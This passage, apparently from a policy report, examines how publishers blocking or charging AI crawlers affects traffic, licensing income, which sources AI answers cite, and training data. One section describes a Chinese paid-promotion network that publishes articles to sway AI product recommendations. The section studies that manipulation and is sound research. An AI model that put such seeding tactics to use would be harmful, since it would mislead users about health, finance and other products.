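| Comscore, browsing by a panel of American households | −6.3% | −14% to +2% |

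The Comscore panel matters most for advertising income because it records visits by people, while a fall in SimilarWeb's numbers could be partly due to blocked bots no longer being counted. The estimated fall in the panel's visits is about as large as the other estimates, but its range includes zero. A second method, which builds a closer comparison group for the sites that blocked, estimates a fall of only 1.8%, also with a range that includes zero.

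Several checks support the finding. When Zhao and Berman repeated the analysis 50 times with random blocking dates, no run showed a fall as large as the one found with the real dates. Falling traffic in the previous week did not make a site more likely to block. Most sites changed nothing else in robots.txt at the same time.

Zhao and Berman's explanation is less convincing. They suggest that AI products mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them directly. But blocking a training crawler doesn't change a model that has already been trained, so it could hardly have reduced mentions of a newspaper within six weeks. Blocking a search crawler could have worked that fast, but Zhao and Berman note that few readers reached news sites through chatbots at the time. Only six sites never blocked, so an unrelated run of news that favoured them could also have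 affected the comparison.

The effect also seems to have been limited to the largest sites and may have been temporary. Among 500 news sites ranked by traffic, Zhao and Berman found a fall of about 7% in the top 50. Estimates for smaller sites were closer to zero and too uncertain to show a rise or a fall. Estimates for the original sites stayed negative over a longer period, but after about 20 weeks they were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

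The main analysis stops before May 2024, when Google introduced AI answers in search. Blocking could now reduce a newspaper's traffic more, because more people find sources through AI products. It could also reduce traffic less, or even increase it, if an AI product that can't read an article sends people to the newspaper instead of answering them. The study doesn't show which effect is larger. It also examines blocking through requests in robots.txt, not the server blocks that charging usually requires.

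If blocking did reduce a site's human visits by 7%, charging would have to make up the lost revenue before the site gained anything. For the site with a million visits worth two cents each, the loss would be $1,400 a month, which would take 1.4 million paid fetches at a tenth of a cent each to recover. With a price, unlike a complete block, crawlers that pay can still read the site and mention it, so the loss would come from the AI companies that refused to pay.

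### Whether the money pays for new work

The case for paying publishers depends on the payments supporting work that would not otherwise exist. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* argues that AI companies should care about this too, since their products become less useful if publishers can no longer afford to produce good material. This gives AI companies as a group a reason to pay, but a single company has less reason, because it bears the whole cost of its payments while its competitors can read much of the resulting work for free.

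Zhao and Berman found no early collapse in newsroom hiring. News publishers advertised fewer jobs overall after the pandemic, but after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, advertisements for writers, editors and similar staff held up better than those for other jobs and became a larger share of the total. Job advertisement data don't include redundancies or show whether posts were filled, so a newsroom can shrink while its share of advertisements grows.

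Compared with 100 large retail sites, news sites increased interactive elements such as buttons and forms by 68%, and components that often carry advertising and tracking by 50%. The number of pages of text did not grow. Zhao and Berman interpret this as a move towards material that a language model can't easily reproduce. The increase in advertising technology also suggests that publishers were trying to earn more from each remaining visitor. Code on a page is an indirect measure of journalism, though, because a redesign could produce the same figures without any change in what reporters do.

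None of these findings shows the effect of licence money, because Zhao and Berman compared news sites with shops rather than comparing publishers that had licensing deals to those that didn't. The form of payment may matter as much as the amount. News Corp could spend a fixed fee of $50 million on reporting or on dividends, and the fee would stay the same whether the company added an investigation or cancelled one, at least until the contract came up for renewal.

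Pay per use rewards publishers for each new article, but the payments are small compared with the cost of original reporting. To recover its cost, a $50,000 investigation would have to contribute to five million answers at one cent per answer, or be fetched 50 million times at a tenth of a cent per fetch. A guide to a common tax question costs less to write and may be useful for longer. These payments would therefore support cheap reference pages better than investigations, unless buyers paid much more for exclusive reporting.

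Google's pilot could also influence what publishers write. Some participants see it as a chance to learn which material is most valuable to Google's AI and to produce more of it, according to The Information. Sites about niche subjects with committed readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to earn more. Publishers may tailor their writing to these payments as they once did to search rankings, but with less information, since a monthly total does not show which page earned the money.

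Payments to a website may do nothing to sustain material that volunteers write. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), cited by Zhao and Berman, found that after ChatGPT appeared, visits and new questions fell at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that some popular Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT could cover lost more readers and edits than other articles. Burtch and colleagues found no similar decline in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

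Google has a licensing agreement with Stack Overflow, which doesn't have to share the fee with the programmers who wrote the answers. Even if it did, many people who used to ask questions there would still take them to a chatbot. Stack Overflow can keep selling its old answers for years while fewer people ask about newer software.

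## What agents find when reliable sources block or charge

Few publishers earn much from AI access yet, but many already block it. Reliable news sites block it far more often than unreliable ones, so agents may end up with fewer and worse sources.

### Who turns AI crawlers away

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, checked 4,079 news and information sites for robots.txt rules against 63 AI crawlers. They used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers grade outlets by hand, to classify 3,369 sites as reputable and 710 as spreading misinformation. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The average reputable site listed 15.5 AI crawlers, and the average misinformation site listed fewer than one.

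Reputable sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, and the gap has grown. Copies in the Internet Archive show that 23% of the reputable sites disallowed an AI crawler in September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025, when the data end. Over the same period, the share of misinformation sites disallowing one rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

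Popularity may partly explain why reputable sites restrict AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do, since popular sites have more to lose and more staff to write the rules. *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites estimates that about 25% of the thousand most popular sites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity alone can't account for their result, but their main check compares the popularity of the restricting sites in each group, not how often equally popular sites restrict crawlers. They also checked by hand the 14 working misinformation sites among the 10,000 most visited and found that four (29%) disallowed an AI crawler. That is about three times the rate for misinformation sites in general and half the rate for reputable ones, though 14 sites are too few to settle the matter.

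Since robots.txt is only a request, Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also tested how servers respond. They asked for each site's home page under a neutral name, then again as ClaudeBot, an Anthropic crawler. Servers refused ClaudeBot at 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites. For a second Anthropic crawler name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The two kinds of site therefore differ much less in what their servers refuse than in what their robots.txt files disallow. The server test is more relevant to charging, which depends on withholding content, but it covered only two crawler names.

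An agent answering a live question also needs search and fetch crawlers more than training crawlers, which reliable publishers are less willing to admit. Zhu (2026), in *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons*, studied 9,611 news and media publishers. Of the outlets rated high for factual accuracy, 47% restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those rated low. The highly rated outlets restricted a company's training crawler 18 percentage points more often than its search crawler, compared with 4 points for the low-rated outlets. The gap narrowed after July 2024, when a one-click tool from Cloudflare made it easy to block AI crawlers as a class and restrictions on search crawlers began to catch up.

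### Which sources AI answers cite

None of this shows what a user reads, because a retrieval system chooses among the pages it can reach. IPPR put 100 news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the answers above its search results) and examined more than 2,500 links. ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers, the Telegraph in 4%, GB News in 3%, the Sun in 1% and the Daily Mail in none. The BBC, Britain's most popular news outlet, did not appear in ChatGPT or Gemini, but it was a source for 36% of Perplexity's answers and 52.5% of the AI Overviews.

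This was a small test. According to Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands led by BBC*, another AI model wrote the questions, and Google produced an overview for only 61 of them. The tests ran in October and November 2025, and IPPR warns that the sources can change overnight. A gap between 58% and zero is too large to be chance, but the difference between appearing in three answers and appearing in one is too small to rank outlets.

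Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed about 24,000 conversations from March to May 2025, in which users asked their own questions and compared AI search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the 366,000 citations pointed to news outlets. The top 20 outlets received 67.3% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, 31.9% of those from Google's and 28.5% of those from Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models.

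News is only a small part of what these systems cite, and the concentration of citations looks different outside news. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that 42.9% of the overviews' citations went to sites outside the 100 most cited, spread across 7,366 sites. This was a broader range than on the first page of ordinary results for the same searches.

Yang also found little sign that unreliable outlets had replaced closed ones. Outlets rated high-quality received 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. The published ratings covered only about four-fifths of the news citations, so the true shares could be lower. A study by fög (2025), a research centre at the University of Zurich, likewise found that ChatGPT and Perplexity mostly cited serious journalism, and that more than 90% of their answers were correct.

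The effect of blocking on viewpoint is harder to judge. In Yang's data, left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of the news citations from each of the three companies' models, and right-leaning outlets received at most 1.2%. Yang classified outlets by the party registration of the people who shared their links on Twitter. The imbalance is poor evidence that blocking causes skew, because audits of ordinary search engines had found a similar tilt before AI answers existed.

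### Blocking, licensing, ranking and audience

A newspaper may be missing from an answer because it blocked the crawler, a rival has a licence, the system ranked other pages higher, or its audience is small. Large outlets rank well, get most of the licences, and block more often than small ones, so an audit that only counts citations cannot separate these causes, as Yang acknowledges. Comparing the same outlet in two settings can help separate them, because its audience and journalism stay the same.

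In IPPR's test, the BBC appeared in more than half of Google's AI Overviews but never in Gemini, which Google also runs. The most likely reason is that the BBC blocked Gemini. Tobitt notes that publishers could refuse Gemini at the time without harming their place in Google's search results, but could not do the same with AI Overviews. The two products may also choose sources differently, and this is only one publisher.

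Blocking had less effect on Perplexity. The BBC's robots.txt file disallows Perplexity's crawler, yet the BBC received 31% of Perplexity's links to publishers, more than any other news source. Perplexity told critics that it respects robots.txt but also relies on other companies' crawlers, and that it had updated its agreements with those companies.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same variety among six chatbots questioned about BBC stories. Over 14 days in February 2026, the researchers asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions, each based on a report the BBC had published that day in one of six languages, so the BBC was always a correct source. The table gives the results for four of the chatbots.

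| Chatbot | Correct answers | Answers citing the BBC |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 28.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 0% |

Suzgun and colleagues think the companies' compliance with the BBC's restrictions explains the last column at least as well as their search quality does. They cite a DataDome test in which asking Grok for one page set off 16 fetches from 12 IP addresses, none of them labeled as Grok's.

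The most useful comparison for licensing is between ChatGPT's web version and its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model. *ChatGPT as a news recommender system* compares their sources across more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. According to The Decoder, two sites owned by OpenAI's licensing partner Axel Springer, welt.de and bild.de, made up about 13% of references in the web version and 2% in the API. The publishers, their audiences and their robots.txt files are the same for both versions.

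That doesn't prove that the licence made the difference, because the two versions search differently. The API cited Wikipedia and obscure sites more often, and public broadcasters' share was 12.2% there, compared with 34.6% on the web. But the two Springer sites did more than six times as well in the web version, while public broadcasters did nearly three times as well, and this extra advantage fits the licensing explanation. A later German study by the think tank Agora, summarised in Fink & Fuchs' *The New Gatekeepers*, found that ChatGPT cited welt.de more often than the other nine sites in its top ten combined. None of the other four AI products tested cited welt.de most often.

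Licensing is a weaker explanation for the Guardian's lead in IPPR's test. The Guardian has a deal with OpenAI, but Google's Gemini also cited it more than any other outlet, in 53% of its answers. The Guardian's large, free archive may matter as much as the deal.

AI systems sometimes miss an open page because they don't find it. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026) reports a test in which three models were asked how much groundwater a German factory may extract, and until what year. CORRECTIV, an investigative newsroom, had published both figures on a freely accessible page. GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 replied that they couldn't find the figures, and Gemini 3 gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the page's address, all three answered correctly. The page, its owner and the models were the same in both trials, so neither blocking nor licensing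 can explain the first failure. One example can't show how common such failures are, but the test would be easy to repeat on a thousand articles.

### What happened when sites could leave Google's answers

*Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026), the best-designed study of a change in access, examined whether sites used a Google setting that keeps their pages out of AI features without a penalty in ordinary search. Google gave the setting to all sites worldwide on 31 August 2026, after Britain's competition authority turned its January proposal into an order in June. The study concentrated on about 22,000 sites that already disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt.

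Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their place in the ordinary results but stopped appearing as sources in AI Overviews. For each of 129,000 search terms, the data include two results pages from before 31 August and one from after. Liu tracked each site on the same search terms and compared the change for sites that disallowed AI crawlers with the change for about 180,000 sites that did not.

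Almost no sites withdrew from AI Overviews. A week after the setting opened, AI Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of the restricting sites that Liu could track closely. Over eleven weeks, sites that had refused Google's AI training gained 1.1 percentage points in citations relative to the unrestricted sites, from a base of 43%. That figure would have been negative if many of them had withdrawn. It was −2.6 points when Liu let the biggest sites count in full, but that fall came from Amazon, Reddit and PubMed Central, a medical archive, all of which Google still cites.

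Amazon's case shows how much ranking can affect citations without any change in access. In the first week of September, its citation rate on a fixed set of searches fell from 60% to 25%. The rates for eBay and Home Depot, which had not refused Google's AI training, fell as far. Liu attributes such falls to a change in how Google chose its sources, and most of the large sites had recovered by November.

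Sites stayed in the overviews even though two randomised experiments that Liu cites found that overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. They may have stayed because a site gains little by leaving on its own. Many publishers seem willing to refuse training, which brings them nothing, but to remain in any product that sends them some readers. This is reassuring about the sources available for Google's answers, but it is weaker evidence about agents that send sites almost no visitors, since publishers gain little by staying open to them. Eleven weeks is also a short time, and some publishers may be waiting for others to move first.

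### When another outlet has the same facts

In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 90.4% of the questions correctly without ever citing the BBC. The questions covered events that happened after its training, so the answers could not have been in its training data. Without web search, the models got only 51% to 61% of the English-language questions right, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of the correct answers must therefore have come from other outlets that carried the same facts.

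This substitution protects the person asking, but it leaves the BBC with no visit, no credit and little to sell. Payment systems don't correct for this, because under pay per use the outlet that rewrote the story would collect the fee if the agent read its version.

The scores overstate this protection. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated one day's questions without the multiple-choice options, accuracy across the six chatbots fell from 87% to about 71%. Of the 1,497 errors in the main test, 71.5% occurred because the chatbot found no suitable page or found one on the same subject with different details. For example, a BBC report in Hindi put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources said 10% to 12%, and the models repeated the English figure. Accuracy on Hindi questions was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five languages. Chatbots answering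 in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

Suzgun and colleagues attribute the Hindi gap mainly to poor indexing of Hindi pages, and add that their requests came from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English results. Blocking didn't cause the gap, but the failures show what happens when the best source is unavailable for any reason. An agent can find dozens of substitutes for one paper's account of a national story, but the nearest substitute for a report on an incident in one village may describe a different incident, and the model will answer from it with confidence. Charging for or blocking access to a local paper's site would therefore harm answers more than doing the same to a national paper's account of an election.

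In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) found that AI models often answered questions about Canadian news without crediting the original outlet. They asked four leading models, with web search turned on, about 140 Canadian news articles. Depending on the model, 54% to 81% of responses covered enough of the original article that many readers would rarely need to open it. Only 52% of responses linked to a Canadian site, and 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When asked directly for the outlet's name, models gave it in 74% to 97% of cases, so they could usually identify the source but often didn't name it unless asked.

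The models also handled stories behind paywalls. Another outlet usually had a free version, but in some cases the companies' own logs listed the paywalled address, which suggests that the paywall blocked people but not machines. Bridgman and Owen also asked about 2,267 stories with search turned off. Of the responses about events from before the models' training ended, 74% showed at least partial knowledge of the story, and 92% of those responses gave no source.

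The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, as reported in The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, found that one in ten people worldwide uses chatbots for news each week, and that only 4% of active users regularly click through to the original. Few users will therefore notice that an answer is based on a rewritten story or that a better source was closed to the agent.

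### Who supplies the free pages

Some businesses publish free pages mainly so that AI systems will read them. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, traced one such network in China. They paid a marketing company to publish two articles about a fictional company, then identified other accounts with the same pattern of coordinated posting. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three platforms and classed 466,357 of the accounts' articles as paid promotion.

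These accounts have almost no human audience. The median account on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had nine followers. The accounts mostly promote ordinary products, but 17% of the articles for lesser-known brands concerned health products and 14% concerned financial services, where bad advice can cause harm. Ranked lists and buying recommendations rose from 16% of the network's Bilibili articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025, after Chinese AI assistants had gained web search.

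Tang and colleagues then asked nine American and Chinese AI systems which product to buy in categories that the network covers. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the 1,580 cited pages that could still be opened. The share rises to 7.2% if copies on other sites are counted, and to 20% if every page that mentions the promoted brand is counted, including genuine coverage. In a second round of questions, the answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the same category 68% of the time.

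That doesn't prove that the articles worked. A client's chance of being named had no relation to how many articles it had bought, and some clients are real companies with independent reviews. Tang and colleagues also didn't test whether reliable review sites were missing because they had blocked the crawlers. The study does establish that some of the free text agents read comes from people who pay to have it read, and who have no reason to charge agents or block them.

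*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 publishing platforms connected to sites that AI search products often cite. At 15 of them, new users faced only low or moderate obstacles to opening an account and posting.

Retrieval systems can filter out much of this material, which may be why Yang found so few low-quality news sources. Filtering seems weaker in other cases. According to The Decoder, asking ChatGPT for a wider range of news sources brought in more partisan and propaganda sites, including one with reported links to the Russian government. Filtering also seems weaker for product advice, which has fewer established authorities than news and whose promoters study what the systems tend to select.

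### When a better source is worth its price

All of this evidence concerns blocking and licensing, and no published study has measured how charging agents changes the sources they cite. The closest evidence comes from Rahaman and colleagues' simulated market, in which agents with bigger budgets gave better answers. A publisher could test the effect by charging for a random half of its new articles and then asking several agents questions about both halves. Until then, the effect can only be estimated by calculation.

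If a paid page gives the right answer 95% of the time and the best free page 85%, buying the paid page prevents one error in every ten questions on average. It is therefore worth up to a tenth of what an error would cost. At a price of one cent, an agent should buy it only when an error would cost more than ten cents.

Suppose an agent gets 1,000 questions. For 700 of them, such as a film's release date, an error does the user five cents' worth of harm. For 250, such as a shop's opening hours, the harm is 50 cents, and for the other 50, such as a tax deadline, it is $20. The table shows what happens at different prices if the agent buys a page whenever it is worth more than its price.

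| Price of the paid page | Questions on which the agent buys | Wrong answers | Cost of the errors | Publisher's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cent | 1,000 | 50 | $58.00 | $1.00 |
| 1 cent | 300 | 120 | $61.50 | $3.00 |
| 6 cents | 50 | 145 | $74.00 | $3.00 |
| Not for sale | 0 | 150 | $174.00 | $0 |

At one cent, the agent answers all the film questions from free pages. Most of the wrong answers remain, but the cost of errors falls by almost two-thirds because the agent buys access where mistakes are expensive. Raising the price to six cents earns the publisher nothing extra and adds 25 wrong answers. The complete block in the last row is by far the worst outcome for users. By this calculation, a price that agents will pay harms answers less than a block does.

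The table assumes that the buyer of the page also bears the loss from an error, but usually the AI company pays for the page and the user bears the loss. If the company loses one cent of business from annoyed customers for every dollar its users lose, the paid page is worth a twentieth of a cent to it on a 50-cent question and two cents on a $20 question. At a price of one cent, the company would buy the page for only 50 questions instead of 300, though users would have paid for the other 250.

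This model fits news badly. Somebody who gets a wrong answer about how a councillor voted loses almost nothing personally, so the page is worth almost nothing to the agent. But if many voters get the same wrong answer, the harm falls on everyone else in the town. Agents may therefore use free sources to answer questions about public affairs, even when the paid ones are clearly better.

An agent can also use free pages to decide when to pay. Suppose it reads two free pages, each right 85% of the time, whose errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 72% of questions, and they will disagree on about 26%. If the agent buys the paid page only when they disagree, it will answer about 96% of questions correctly. That is slightly better than buying the page every time, at about a quarter of the cost.

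That works only if the free pages are independent. If the second copies the first, the two always agree, so the agent never buys and its accuracy stays at 85%. News sites often rewrite the same agency report. In the Chinese network, Tang and colleagues found 17,280 cases in which a title on one platform matched a title on another. Between pairs of accounts that regularly copied each other, the second version typically appeared about half an hour after the first.

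## How blocking and charging change training data

When a site blocks an agent, the agent's answers change at once, and they recover as soon as the site reopens or the agent finds the same facts elsewhere. Training data change more slowly. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which a program has it predict each next token in a huge body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. Each page changes many parameters very slightly. Nobody can then look up the page inside the model, and the only sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without that page.

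Training is hard to charge for. An article of 1,000 tokens is one part in 15 billion of a training set of 15 trillion tokens, and nobody can say what it contributed, so publishers can't charge by use. If they charge per access, they are paid once for a copy that the buyer can reuse for every later model. Publishers have therefore mostly sold training rights for flat fees. In the public news contracts, Jia and colleagues found no sign of royalties that rise when the buyer trains again.

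### How quickly websites closed

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of the websites behind AI training data. It covered about 14,000 web domains from C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training sets built from Common Crawl. These domains were the 2,000 largest contributors to each set, with overlaps removed, and 10,000 chosen at random. For each domain, the researchers collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from the Wayback Machine, from January 2016 to April 2024. The table gives the share of text that came from sites whose robots.txt fully disallowed at least one AI organisation's crawler.

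| Text | 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the three sets | About 1% | 5–7% |
| The largest sites | Under 3% | 20–33% |
| News sites among the largest | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Websites restricted crawling much more after OpenAI and Google named their AI crawlers in mid-2023. News sites, forums and social media added the most restrictions, so a developer who obeys robots.txt gets training data with a larger share of company websites and online shops. Terms of service were even stricter than robots.txt. Between 45% and 55% of the text came from sites whose terms limited how others could use it, but crawlers usually ignore these terms.

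No single developer lost as much as the table suggests, because Longpre and colleagues counted a site as restricted if it refused at least one of the organisations. Among the largest sites in C4, those that refused OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% each for Anthropic and Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. Site owners had to list each crawler by name, and many probably left out those they hadn't heard of.

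*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) found that applying the robots.txt files of January 2025 to FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, removed 8% of its tokens. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, between 40% and 50% of reputable news sites disallowed Common Crawl's crawler by May 2025, while fewer than 5% of misinformation sites did. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* reported that CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers opting out of Common Crawl.

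Refusing AI training is about to get easier for websites. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a shared opt-out signal drafted by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that the Internet Engineering Task Force had already been working on a standard for nearly two years. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* explains that one rule in robots.txt will reach every participating company, and that OpenAI expects to implement it in the coming months. This should shrink the differences among those four companies. Meta isn't one of them, so a site that relied only on the shared signal could opt out of training by the participants but stay open to Meta.

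### Old copies outlast a refusal

A new robots.txt rule stops future crawls but doesn't remove copies from earlier ones. Common Crawl's free archive holds about 339 billion page snapshots collected over 18 years, according to Project Timestamper's *Timestamping a giant record of the Web* (2026).

Publishers have tried to get their pages removed from Common Crawl's archives. Southern's *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (2026) reports that Common Crawl says its archive format doesn't allow editing after publication. The Atlantic found that the organisation's search tool showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained Times articles. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* (2025) adds that the tool gave the same false result for more than 1,000 other domains, and that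 at least one publisher had concluded from it that its pages were gone. It also reports that Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, called the charge that the organisation had lied to publishers "untrue".

Since September 2025, Common Crawl has published a list of everyone who has sent it a legal request to opt out. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many users of its data had not known about these requests. One entry, from the News/Media Alliance, covers more than 900 news sites, according to Tobitt. In the News/Media Alliance's *Letter to Common Crawl* (2026), publishers also asked for prompt removal on request and a public ban on unauthorised AI use.

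Deleting a page from Common Crawl, even completely, doesn't remove it from dataset copies that people have already downloaded. According to Longpre and colleagues, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma have each been downloaded at least 100,000 times. Blocking therefore mostly affects text that a publisher hasn't written yet.

### Training with and without the opted-out pages

Fan and colleagues tested what a model loses when its developer respects sites' restrictions on crawlers. They removed every FineWeb-Edu page whose site disallowed all crawlers or any of 11 AI crawlers. They trained two models of the same design from scratch, one on the full collection and one on the reduced one. They trained a third model on the reduced collection without the pages of 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

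On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, models averaged 42.5% when trained with the opted-out pages, 42.8% without them, and 42.6% when news was also removed. The near tie is convincing, but the tests are noisy. On one of them, the model trained without the opted-out pages scored 57.5% and the one trained with them scored 52.2%, a gap that missing text would not explain. The model trained on the reduced collection was, however, worse at facts from tables and lists and at rejecting claims altered to mislead it.

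Every model read the same number of tokens from a much larger supply, so other pages replaced the missing ones. The experiment therefore measures how well the rest of the web substitutes for closed sites. A developer that already uses every good page it can find would also have less training data, and Fan and colleagues didn't test that case.

For specialised subjects, the researchers used a method that needed less computation. They started with a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from sites that hadn't opted out. They then trained it on 100 billion more, either from the same sites alone or with the opted-out pages on one subject added back. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

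| Test | No opted-out pages | Medical pages restored | News pages restored | Maths and science pages restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical research questions | 61.4 | 63.0 | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Public health and science claims | 44.5 | 46.9 | 44.7 | 45.6 |
| Facts from Reuters articles | 65.1 | 65.1 | 64.6 | 65.3 |

Medicine is the only subject in which restoring the pages clearly helped. The gain was about two percentage points, and in a shorter run the biomedical score didn't rise at all. The restored medical sites, which include WebMD, Healthline and BioMed Central, held about 10 billion tokens in the collection, compared with about 1 billion for the news sites, so the result doesn't show that a medical page helps a model more than a news article does.

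News proved easy to replace, partly because other sites copy it. Fan and colleagues looked for passages of 50 consecutive tokens that also appear in New York Times articles. They found them in 0.354% of the documents in the full collection. Removing every site that opted out lowered that share by only about a quarter, to 0.267%. One remaining match was a Times article on a personal blog that doesn't block crawlers.

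Fan and colleagues also wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Times articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, and the model trained without opted-out pages answered 27.5% correctly. Guessing would give 25%. They interpreted the gap as a loss of specific knowledge, but a difference of 14 questions could easily be chance.

### From small models to large ones

Those Times scores show why a 1.5-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to a commercial one. It had learned almost nothing from the newspaper, so excluding the newspaper's articles from training could barely lower its score. In the same test, scores for Qwen2.5 models rose from 24.4% at half a billion parameters to 36.4% at 7 billion. Larger models learn rarer facts, so the gap on such facts probably widens with size. Fan and colleagues say they don't know how their results scale.

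Results from small models can reverse in larger ones. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest, which copied a widely used recipe for high-quality text, kept 2.1% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes on the sample and on each version, with many passes over the data, and measured how well the models predicted other text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. Models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered sample if trained long enough. Large models even gained from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled.

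Both sides of the dispute over closure can use this finding. If nearly any text helps a large model, a developer can replace the tokens it loses by filtering less strictly, but each page it is refused would also have helped the model. The finding also does not yet apply in practice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their whole Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens would start to beat training on a filtered version at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. By the formula they use, that is roughly 160,000 times the computation needed to train a model of 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. For now, developers get better results by selecting data carefully, which requires good pages to choose from.

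### Who can still train

Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe how it was trained, in the strictest large-scale attempt so far to respect websites' opt-outs. They applied the robots.txt files of January 2025 to crawls from 2013 to 2024, so a site that opted out in 2024 was removed from the older crawls as well. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They also used a training method that ignores some of the tokens when it corrects the model, which stops the model from memorizing passages.

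Apertus came close to the best fully open models on tests in many languages. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that it was downloaded more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limit its competitiveness. The missing 8% is unlikely to have caused these weaknesses, since Apertus is also small by commercial standards and its makers had far less money than commercial developers. Their largest training runs used 4,096 processors. The Swiss AI Initiative has since released version 1.5, which adds reasoning and can take in more than text.

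Three kinds of developer now face different supplies of text.

| Text | Company with old crawls and money for licences | Project that uses Common Crawl as it stands | Project that applies current opt-outs to old crawls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages copied before the site refused | Keeps them | Can download them | Deletes them |
| Pages published after the site refused | Can buy them | Goes without | Goes without |
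| Articles that open sites have republished | Has them | Has them | Has them |

Old crawls are less of a private advantage than they first appear, because Common Crawl gives everyone a large collection of them. The advantage grows with time, as more of the information models should cover dates from after 2023. The advantage also depends on whether Common Crawl survives. PPC Land reports that the organisation depended almost entirely on one family's foundation for 15 years.

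Charges would make a project like Common Crawl much more expensive. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives the size of the latest crawl as 2.2 billion pages from 34.2 million domains. At Pay Per Crawl's lowest price, a tenth of a cent per page, those pages would have cost $2.2 million, or about $26 million a year for monthly crawls of that size. The whole archive would cost $339 million at the same price.

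A developer who paid by the page would also pay for pages it later threw away. If an average page held 1,000 tokens, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would need 15 billion pages, or $15 million at the lowest price. A common filter that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps only 13% of the text, so the developer would have to buy about 115 billion pages, for $115 million, to have 15 trillion tokens left. A large company could afford this, though it would more likely sign a few flat-fee deals. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 public deals that Jia and colleagues collected. A university could not afford either the pages or the flat-fee deals.

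Longpre and colleagues found that some sites had stopped listing AI crawlers one by one and instead disallowed every crawler, including those of researchers. In *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (2026), Macpherson and Tumadóttir, who lead work at Public Knowledge and Creative Commons, object to exclusive agreements, which keep data even from rivals willing to pay.

### What other text can replace

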